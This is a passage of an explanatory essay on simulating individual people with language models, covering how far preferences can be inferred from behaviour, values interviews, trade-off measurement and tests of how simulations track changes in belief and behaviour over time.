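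Both training projects also gave the model a reason for each action. Shoppers had explained only a few of their clicks, so the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the missing reasons from the web page and the action. In *Customer-R1*, removing the reasons lowered accuracy from 39.6% to 34.2%. Lu and colleagues state that they designed such reasons to improve predictions, not to reproduce how people think, so a reason that improves a prediction may not be the shopper's own.

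In *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 read the OPeRA click records, guess the beliefs behind each choice and write a profile of the shopper. The model predicted 25.7% of next actions exactly with this profile, compared with 17.1% with the survey and interview profile and 19.1% with no profile. They report holding back some sessions for a separate test on product categories but don't mention doing so for this one, so the profile may have been based partly on sessions it was then used to predict.

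The same method did poorly at recovering personality. When the model used a single interpretation of each shopper, its trait estimates had a correlation of about zero or slightly below with the shoppers' questionnaire answers. Combining seven competing interpretations raised the average correlation to 0.10, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.26. Chen and colleagues call the step from browsing to personality "under-determined", because a careful shopper may be anxious, short of money or fond of reading reviews. The questionnaire is also an imperfect standard, but the results show that a profile can help predict clicks without describing the person well.

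### When a richer description does worse

*Large Behavior Model* (2026), a study of retail customers, reports larger gains from better summaries of what customers had done than from bigger models. But more detail doesn't always help. Choi, Lee and colleagues (*What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation*, 2026) simulated the response to one online campaign for a jelly product. Google displayed the campaign 974,423 times to five groups, such as fathers aged 55 to 64, and people clicked 3,578 times, or about 102 times per group per day.

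With a basic description of each group (age, gender, parental status, income range and interests), the simulation's daily predictions were off by 24.9 clicks on average. Adding the time and a personality raised the error to 26.1, which is within the variation between runs. Adding an occupation as well raised it to 37.7. The personality and occupation can't have been facts about the people who saw the advertisement, because thousands of people don't share one personality or one occupation. The customer summaries, by contrast, came from real purchases.

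The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the extra detail. All these prompts included a hint that younger adults ignore advertisements more than older ones do, and rephrasing it slightly raised the basic error from 24.9 to 35.2. When Choi and colleagues removed the general reminder that most people ignore advertisements, the simulation predicted more than 900,000 clicks. Because the study covered only one campaign, five groups and one small model, it is best read as a warning against padding a description with plausible detail.

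### One record, three sets of goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even a builder who solved all these problems and could predict everything the father will do couldn't work out what the father wants from behaviour alone.

They describe a person using two components. The reward function *R* gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner *p* turns those wants into behaviour, and it includes all his skill, biases and mistakes. Together they produce his policy *π*, which specifies what he does in every situation:

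*p*(*R*) = *π*.

The builder knows the person's policy *π* and is trying to infer the reward function *R*. A single entry in the record, such as the father staying at the office at six on Friday with work unfinished, could have come from any of three quite different men.

| | Reward for staying | Reward for going home | How he decides | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to stay | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward | Stays |
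| Wants to go home | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower reward, by mistake | Stays |
| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Stays whatever the rewards are | Stays |

More records don't help, because the same construction works for a record of any length. If the father goes home on Fridays when the work is finished, then the first man wants to go home on those days, the second wants to stay and gets it wrong again, and the third still wants nothing. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because a planner could ignore the rewards and produce that behaviour anyway. For example, the father's timesheets could also fit a man who cares only about breeding pigeons and is very bad at arranging his life around it.

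A simulation of any of these men would get a perfect score for predicting the father's behaviour. But an agent acting for the father should protect his time at the office if he is like the first man, and get him home if he is like the second. The job offers discussed earlier could distinguish four kinds of father only because we assumed that each would respond to an offer in a recognisably human way.

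### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right man

The second and third men seem far-fetched, but both explanations are very simple by Armstrong and Mindermann's measure, which is the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation, therefore doesn't rule them out.

Any explanation that reproduces the father's behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each of the three men in the table can be specified by adding a few instructions to that description. The program for the third man is little more than "do what the father does, and want nothing". All three explanations are therefore close to the shortest possible.

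The true explanation is probably longer, because it would have to specify which late evenings were mistakes, how large each mistake was, and why a ringing phone sways the father more than a colleague at the door. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it. Even if the true explanation were short, simplicity couldn't distinguish the father's wants from their opposites, because reversing both his wants and how he acts on them leaves his behaviour unchanged and lengthens the program by little more than two minus signs.

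The length of a program depends on the programming language, so someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, but they would need to know the true explanation first.

### Assumptions about error

People judge what others want all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond what they observe. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and think a few modest ones might be enough for a model to infer the rest from data. For example, assuming that nobody consistently does what he least wants rules out the second man in the table.

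The harder disputes are between explanations that are all believable. A common assumption is that people make random mistakes but choose what they want more often than not. Suppose the father stays late on 80% of Fridays, and that

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *v* + *b*.

*p* is now the probability that he stays, *v* is how much more he values staying than going home, and *b* is any push towards staying that doesn't reflect what he values, such as habit. The left-hand side is 1.39. If his mistakes are purely random, *b* is 0 and *v* is 1.39, so he prefers to stay at the office. If habit contributes 2, *v* is −0.61, so he would rather go home. A longer record gives a better estimate of *v* + *b* but doesn't show how much of the sum is *v*, just as Kaiser's formula couldn't separate a weak attitude from a difficult act.

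The builder can look for a situation in which the push is absent. Suppose the father sometimes has to decide on Monday when he'll leave on Friday, and in those cases he chooses to stay only 35% of the time. We'd expect that if *v* is −0.61 and habit has no influence on Monday. The inference is reasonable, but it assumes that his Monday choices are the ones free of error, and on Mondays he may forget how much he enjoys the office when it's quiet.

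Economists have considered which choices deserve more trust. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are preferences revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. They identify five conditions that make the two more likely to differ:

- the person chose passively, for example by leaving a default in place;
- the choice was complex;
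- he had little experience of it;
- somebody was marketing an option to him;
- the costs and benefits came at different times.

A builder could use this list to mark the entries in a record that deserve less weight. The father's pension contributions may reflect only what his employer set up, and he got his first job offer before he knew what working seventy hours a week felt like. Online shopping is a poor source by these criteria because the shop markets to him throughout.

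Beshears and colleagues also discuss six ways of getting closer to normative preferences. Two are to make people choose actively and to look at what they choose once they are well informed. A third is to give more weight to choices made after long experience, which Healthcare Economist's *revealed preferences* (2008) explains as a way to allow for early mistakes in a stable environment. But a father's circumstances change as his children grow. If he starts going home earlier once they are teenagers, he may have learned what he wants, or he may enjoy their company more than he did when they were younger.

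The fourth way is to average over many people so that random errors cancel. This works only if the people want the same things, which a person simulation can't assume. The fifth is to fit an explicit model of how people choose, including their errors, similar to the formula above. The sixth is to ask people what they want, and Beshears and colleagues think self-reports should be given some weight.

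Adding the father's statements to the record of his behavior doesn't by itself get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Speaking is also behavior, so his policy already includes it, and a man who wants the opposite of what he says could have said the same words. The builder has to assume that the father is usually sincere and knows something about himself. Still, the errors in his speech probably differ from those in his evening habits. If his words, his Monday choices and his timesheets all suggest the same values, all of them would be misleading only through an unlucky combination of errors.

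### Asking about choices people have made

An interviewer can combine statements with behaviour by asking about a choice the person really made. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) developed such an interview. They wanted a set of shared values for guiding AI models, but the first half of their method also suits simulating one person.

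"What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?" defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a proper conversation. Only the second criterion reflects something he cares about. The paper's chatbot asks participants about meaningful choices they have made and what they paid attention to. It then writes a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of what the person attends to.

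The cards can distinguish people who use the same word. Klingefjord and colleagues give three cards that might all be called honesty. One person attends to the limits of the evidence for what he is saying, another to how the listener might misunderstand him, and the third to whether his words feel true to him. People who value "family" could differ in the same way. One father looks for signs that a child is unhappy, and another checks whether there is enough money for next year's rent. Both would strongly agree that family comes first, but they would probably respond differently to an offer of overtime.

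Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans on three divisive topics, including advice about abortion. Participants also judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation, and the researchers combined these judgments into a "moral graph". 89.1% of participants felt that the process had represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest.

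These results show that people accept the process, but Klingefjord and colleagues did not compare the cards with later behaviour, so it is unknown whether participants act on the values on their cards. People may also readily accept a flattering, well-written description of themselves. Participants said they had a clearer idea of what mattered to them afterwards. The interview may have uncovered their values or, as Slovic's work on preferences suggests, helped to construct them.

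The method also depends on self-report at each step. The participant picks the choice to discuss, remembers it and says what he attended to, and nobody checks any of this. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that such answers are somewhat harder to fabricate than slogans, because a person learns what to look for only by living by a value. Their argument seems plausible for a practised skill, such as noticing a child's mood. It is weaker for memory, since a father asked why he took a job ten years ago may give the reason that makes best sense of his life now.

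OPeRA's browser extension reduces the memory problem by occasionally interrupting shoppers just after an action and asking them to explain it. Their explanations are still self-reports, but shoppers give them seconds after acting rather than years later. However, being asked may change what a shopper does next.

The definition creates another limitation. The interview asks only for criteria that a person wants to uphold or cherish, so it leaves out lived values he doesn't endorse, such as a wish for status he would be embarrassed to admit.

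### What each source can settle

For the father who stays late, the sources answer different questions.

| Evidence | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Door records | When he leaves, and whether deadlines or overtime pay affect it | Whether he wants to be there |
| Choices made in advance or after long experience | Whether he chooses differently under other conditions | Which of his choices are mistakes |
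| Reasons given on the spot | What he is willing and able to say he was considering | Influences he doesn't notice or won't admit |
| Interviews about past choices | Which considerations he recognises as his own | Whether he remembers correctly, acts on them now, or has other concerns he doesn't endorse |

To test whether the interviews add anything, a builder can write the cards first and then predict choices from a later period, once from the behavioural record alone and once from the record and the card. Predicting each father's choices with somebody else's card, as Wang and colleagues did with shoppers' profiles, would show whether the right card matters. If it does, the cards contain useful information about individuals, though by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument this wouldn't prove that a card states what the father wants.

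The builder should therefore write down his assumptions about error and infer the father's values under more than one of them. If the father seems to prefer being at home whether or not the builder assumes habit plays a part, an agent can reasonably decline a late meeting for him. If the answer changes with the assumption, as it did with the 80% of Fridays, the agent should ask the father before declining.

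## Testing trade-offs and reactions over time

When people rate the importance of income and health in a survey, their ratings don't show how much of one they would give up for the other. Suppose two nurses each rate both at 9 out of 10. Their hospital offers them $10,000 a year more to work nights, and both expect that working nights would mean about 20 fewer days a year of feeling well. The first nurse would give up each of those days for $200, or $4,000 in all, so she accepts. The second would want at least $1,000 a day, or $20,000 in all, so she refuses.

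A simulation that returns 9 and 9 for each nurse gets all four ratings right but doesn't help the hospital predict which of them will accept. A finer scale wouldn't fix this, because a nurse could still rate everything highly. Choices can show how much each nurse would need to be paid to give up a good day. The hospital is paying $500 for each lost day, so a nurse who accepts needs $500 or less, and one who refuses needs more. Offers at $250 and $750 would narrow the range. Since people sometimes contradict themselves, a researcher would need several choices around each amount.

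### Choosing between whole lives

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, tested whether a language model's answers reflect the rates at which Americans in general make such trades. Participants read the life stories of two invented people, from birth to death, and were asked "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" In one story, a folk singer from Tennessee tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis. The researchers started from 28 stories and randomly varied the person's income, year of birth and age at death (from 60 to 90). In some pairs, they also added a sentence about hardship at work or good health to one story.

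In spring 2025, 3,050 Americans each chose between six pairs of options. Four weeks later, 2,162 of them made six more choices, including one they had already made. GPT-5.4 then chose between the same pairs. It was told to answer as an adult American and given no information about the individual participant. The human results were not yet public, so the model can't have memorised them.

| Prediction of one person's choice | Correct |
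|---|---|
| Another participant's choice | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering at once | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 68% |
| What most people truly prefer, if known exactly | 71% |
| The same person's choice four weeks apart | 74% |
| What that person truly prefers, if known exactly | 85% |

The two "if known exactly" rows follow from a simple model of the data, which assumes that people choose by a settled preference about 70% of the time and otherwise pick at random. Both of a person's choices then reflect the preference 49% of the time (0.70 × 0.70), and half of the remaining pairs of choices match by luck, which gives the observed 74%. Someone who knew the preference would be right whenever the person followed it and half the time when the person picked at random, or 85% of the time overall. On the average pair of lives, 80% of people have a settled preference for one life and 20% for the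 other.

Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 correctly infers the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when it answers immediately and in 92% when it reasons first. Both estimates could be off by more than 20 points, and the true rates could be as high as 100%. The researchers treat the model's answers on the remaining pairs as guesses, half of which would also match the majority.

This is impressive knowledge of Americans, but a builder of person simulations needs the other 20%. Perfect knowledge of what most people prefer would raise accuracy only to 71%, and the remaining gap to 85% consists entirely of differences between individuals. Abdel Haq and colleagues say that testing whether a model can reveal a specific person's preferences "lies beyond what we can establish". Each person made at most twelve choices, which is too few to work out their trade-off rates when the lives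 differed in so many ways.

They did give GPT-5.4 each participant's age, gender, marital status and number of children, along with eight ratings of the participant's own attitudes, such as how important it was to them to live a long life and to be financially comfortable. With this information, accuracy went from 66% to 68% when the model answered at once and from 68% to 67% when it reasoned first. The model did use the information, since many of its choices changed, but overall they were hardly any closer to the participants' own. We would expect this from the example of the two nurses, although the ratings may have been informative and the model misread them.

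### Right about choices, wrong about rates

Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated what an attribute is worth in money by dividing its effect on choices by the effect of income. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, its choices responded 1.27 times as strongly as people's to income and 1.84 times as strongly to length of life. It therefore valued a longer life, in terms of income, about 1.45 times as much as people did (1.84 / 1.27).

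| GPT-5.4's valuation compared with people's | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Longer life | 44% higher | 126% higher |
| Hardship at work | 32% lower | 75% higher |

For the model answering at once, neither difference from the human value is statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that the model matches people, because its true value for a longer life could plausibly be anywhere from 2% lower to 91% higher than theirs. The model did better on the combined value of everything else in the stories, such as family, career and friendships. Its valuations of the 28 basic stories rose one for one with people's, and human valuations accounted for 84% of the variation in them.

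Reasoning before answering made GPT-5.4 better at predicting choices but worse on these two rates. A good score for predicting choices therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will make sensible trades.

All of these choices are also hypothetical. People who picked the longer, poorer life didn't have to live on the lower income, so hypothetical bias may affect the human trade-off rates used as the standard. To measure a father's own rate, a builder could offer him smaller, more familiar choices, such as between two working weeks that differ in pay and evenings at home. The builder could estimate the rate from half of these choices, test the simulation on the other half, and arrange with the father's employer to carry out a few of them.

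### Four reasons for a different answer

Suppose a researcher counts how many evenings a week the father spends at home, and counts again later. The number in week *t* is

*y*ₜ = *h* + *a*ₜ + *c*ₜ + *n*ₜ.

Here *h* is his steady habit, *a* is his adjustment to current events, *c* is the effect of any lasting change in what he values, and *n* is noise, such as a late train. If the second count comes two weeks after the first and nothing much has happened, *h*, *a* and *c* are the same both times. Subtracting one count from the other leaves only the difference in noise.

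The two-week retest that Park and colleagues use as a benchmark measures how much survey answers vary when nothing has changed. A simulation could reach that benchmark by reproducing a person's habits and still fail to predict what he would do after a divorce.

Adjustment to new circumstances is easy to confuse with a change of values because both alter what a person does. If the father's wife starts working evenings, he will come home earlier to look after the children, perhaps for years, without caring about his evenings any more than before. His options have changed, but he may still trade money for time at the same rate.

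### Predicting later answers

A natural first step is to build a simulation from people's old answers and test it on their newer ones. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) did this with LISS, a panel that has surveyed the same Dutch households for years. For 500 people in each of two tasks, they gave three models background facts and answers from before 2023 and asked them to predict answers from 2023 onwards.

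When predicting answers to LISS's regular yearly questionnaires, GPT-5.4 matched 48% of answers exactly with no information about the person. It matched 51% with 34 background facts, such as age, income and household, and 53% when it also had a profile based on the person's answers from past years and the most relevant of those answers. The simulations did worst on people with unusual answers and on questions where people varied most. They reproduced the overall spread of answers fairly well for politics, religion and family, but less well for personality and for social life and leisure. Jia and colleagues attribute the weaker results to those topics' dependence on lived experience.

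The old and new answers came from different questionnaires, so the study tests prediction across time but can't show who changed. The panel's regular questionnaires repeat, so a researcher could find people whose answers to the same question changed between 2022 and 2023 and check whether the simulations' answers changed in the same way.

Telling a model about current events may not be enough to change its predictions. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, simulated people who had answered surveys repeatedly during the Covid-19 pandemic, and varied whether the prompt included the date and current events. For three of the four models, accuracy stayed within half a percentage point across these prompts. The models usually recognised the date and the events, but this information had little influence on their predictions for a particular person.

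### Who changes their mind, and how far

Belief-updating experiments record changes in people's views directly, though only over minutes. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in Britain for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Participants read three Reddit comments on each topic and gave their view again, on a five-point agreement scale. Six models then simulated each person reading the same comments.

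A person's first answer was the most useful information for predicting their second. When the models knew the first answer, five of the six showed no significant lean towards agreeing or disagreeing in their predictions of the second, though their typical errors still ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 points. When they had to guess the first answer from demographics and personality, all six were systematically wrong about the second as well.

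The simulated pattern of change was also wrong. People mostly kept their view, but those who changed it tended to move further than the simulated people, who made many small changes. The average change can hide this difference. If two people in ten move by two points and the rest stay put, the average is 0.4 points, the same as when four simulated people in ten move by one point each.

The models also failed to predict which comments each participant would find convincing. Their rankings of the comments had almost no correlation with the participants' own (between −0.04 and 0.02). Participants disagreed with one another about which comments were good, while each model tended to rank the same comments highly whoever it was simulating. So even when a model correctly predicted how someone's view would change, it had probably not identified what changed it.

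Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, found that other people's opinions influenced most simulations more strongly than they influenced real people. The 341 participants rated a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel, saw how others had rated it, and could revise their own rating. The gap between a participant's first rating and the others' average correlated at about 0.32 with the change they made. The correlation was higher in 11 of the 12 models tested, and averaged 0.47 in the six that don't reason step by step. The models also changed their ratings more than people did, and whether a person changed their rating was only weakly related to whether their simulation did. The models were open, some were very small, and they were given demographics and a short personality test, so a current model given a long interview might resist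 other people's influence better.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that in one of the 19 follow-up studies of the Twin-2K-500 participants, people with more extreme attitudes changed them slightly less than others did, while digital twins with more extreme attitudes changed them slightly more. By the fitted slopes, a person at the end of the scale moved about two points less than a neutral person, and a twin at the end moved about three points more than a neutral twin, on what was apparently a 100-point scale. The effects are small, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. But if the pattern is general, simulations most readily change the attitudes that people are least willing to change.

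### When behaviour changes

Opinions about penalty shootouts can change in five minutes and change back the same day. *Aligning LLM agents with human learning and adjustment behavior* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) followed choices for longer, using data from a travel experiment in which 15 people chose between an expressway and a local road in each of 160 rounds. The expressway took five minutes when empty but 24 minutes with eight drivers on it, so the best choice depended on what the others chose.

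GPT-4o simulated each driver using recent trips and a written description of how that driver decides. After each of the first 80 rounds, a second copy of GPT-4o compared the predictions with the driver's real choices and revised the description. In the last 80 rounds, used as the test, the simulations got 65.5% of choices right, compared with 54.9% for a model that had only the memory of past trips.

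Liu and colleagues also score each driver's simulation from 0 to 1, combining the share of its predicted choices of a route that were correct with the share of the driver's actual choices of that route that it predicted. The simulations of the three drivers who nearly always took the local road scored 0.83, 0.89 and 0.98. Those of the six who substantially changed their strategy scored between 0.46 and 0.69. The lowest score of all was for one of these six, a driver who took the local road 90% of the time at first and 40% later.

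Liu and colleagues conclude that their method learns how a driver's strategy evolves. Their method was the best of four for four of the six drivers who changed, which gives this conclusion some support. However, a rule that always predicts the local road would have done about as well for the most habitual driver. The low scores for the drivers who changed are also hard to interpret, because these drivers ended up using both roads fairly often, and scores were just as low for drivers who had split their choices evenly all along. The low scores may reflect difficulty in simulating change, or only that these drivers were hard to predict.

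In that experiment the simulations could draw on the driver's experience so far. *How Far are LLMs from Being Our Digital Twins?* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces BehaviorChain, a benchmark that also tests how simulations do when they must build on their own earlier decisions instead. Each chain has 10 to 20 consecutive actions. At each step the model reads about the character and the situation and picks the character's next action from four options. GPT-4o was right 56% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

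When the model's own earlier picks replaced the character's real actions in the story so far, accuracy fell from 53% to 42%. With the real actions supplied, accuracy was about the same at the end of a long chain as at the start, so the drop seems to come from the model building on its own mistakes rather than from the length of the chain. Pohl and colleagues expect a similar "simulation drift" when simulated people keep updating beliefs that were already slightly wrong.

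BehaviorChain's 1,001 characters come from novels and biographies rather than from observation of living people. Novelists usually give a character's actions a point, and biographers leave out most ordinary days. The models did better on older books, which they had probably seen more often in training. A model also wrote the wrong options to express a different personality trait from the real action, so the tested models can often choose correctly by matching the trait. The 56% is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-4o, now an old model, would predict what a living person does over a week. The drop from 53% to 42% is more likely to carry over, because any agent that relies on its own past decisions has the same problem.

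### Freeze the simulation and wait

None of these studies can distinguish adjustment from a lasting change of values. Researchers could test for the difference by freezing a simulation, waiting for a real event in the person's life, and then comparing the simulation's predictions with the person's choices and reactions. A birth would suit this test because the parents know roughly when it will happen, but a house move or retirement would also work.

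Before the birth, the builder collects the father's interview, answers, leaving times and some real choices between pay and free evenings. He repeats the measurements two weeks later to learn how noisy they are. Then he saves the prompt and a dated version of the model, since providers can change a model without notice. After the birth, he tells the simulation only what a neighbour might know, such as that the baby is healthy and the mother has gone back to work. He stores its predictions before looking at anything the father has done since the birth.

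The table shows four invented fathers who were indistinguishable before the birth.

| What the birth did | Evenings at home per week: before, after 3 months, after 2 years | Pay he would give up for a free evening: before, after 2 years | Missing bedtime, after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| His habits held | 2, 2, 2 | $60, $60 | Hardly notices |
| He adjusted for a while | 2, 5, 2 | $60, $60 | Hardly notices |
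| He adjusted for good, because his wife now works evenings | 2, 5, 5 | $60, $60 | Worries about who is with the child |
| He came to value evenings at home more | 2, 5, 5 | $60, $150 | Is sad, and keeps the next evening free |

At three months, the last three fathers look the same. At two years, the last two still spend the same number of evenings at home, and only the trade-off and the reaction distinguish them. The test should offer free evenings when somebody else could look after the child. Otherwise, the third father's answer would include the price of a babysitter. Even then, a higher price may partly reflect a better evening, because an evening with a two-year-old differs from an evening without one.

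The builder needs a comparison group of similar fathers without a new baby, in case the employer changed everyone's hours in the meantime. He also needs three simple predictions to beat:

- the father does what he did before;
- he changes as much as the average new father;
- he does what he himself forecast before the birth.

A simulation that beats the first but not the second has captured the general effect of having a baby, but hasn't been shown to capture anything particular to him. As with kept and broken promises, the builder should score the fathers who changed separately from those who didn't. The builder should also expect some of the most affected fathers to stop answering, since new parents are busy.

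The main drawback is that the test takes more than two years, and by then nobody will be using the frozen model. The data will still be useful, because the builder can repeat the test by giving a newer model only the records from before the birth. That model's training data should end before the period it is predicting, as Zhang and Ma recommend, so that it can't draw on later knowledge of the world.

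A faster version of the test could use existing panels. Kinzinger and Hartmann point out that long-running panels observe the same people's values, opinions and behaviour repeatedly and record changes in their lives. A researcher could take everyone who had a child in a given year, build simulations from their earlier answers and score the simulations against their later answers within weeks. But panels consist mostly of self-reports, so this version would leave out the real choices and most of the reactions.

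In either version, a failed prediction doesn't necessarily show that the simulation was inaccurate, because experience can change people in ways they don't foresee, as it did Schwitzgebel's Daniel. If a father's own forecast is as far off as his simulation's, the simulation may have accurately represented him as he was before he met the child.
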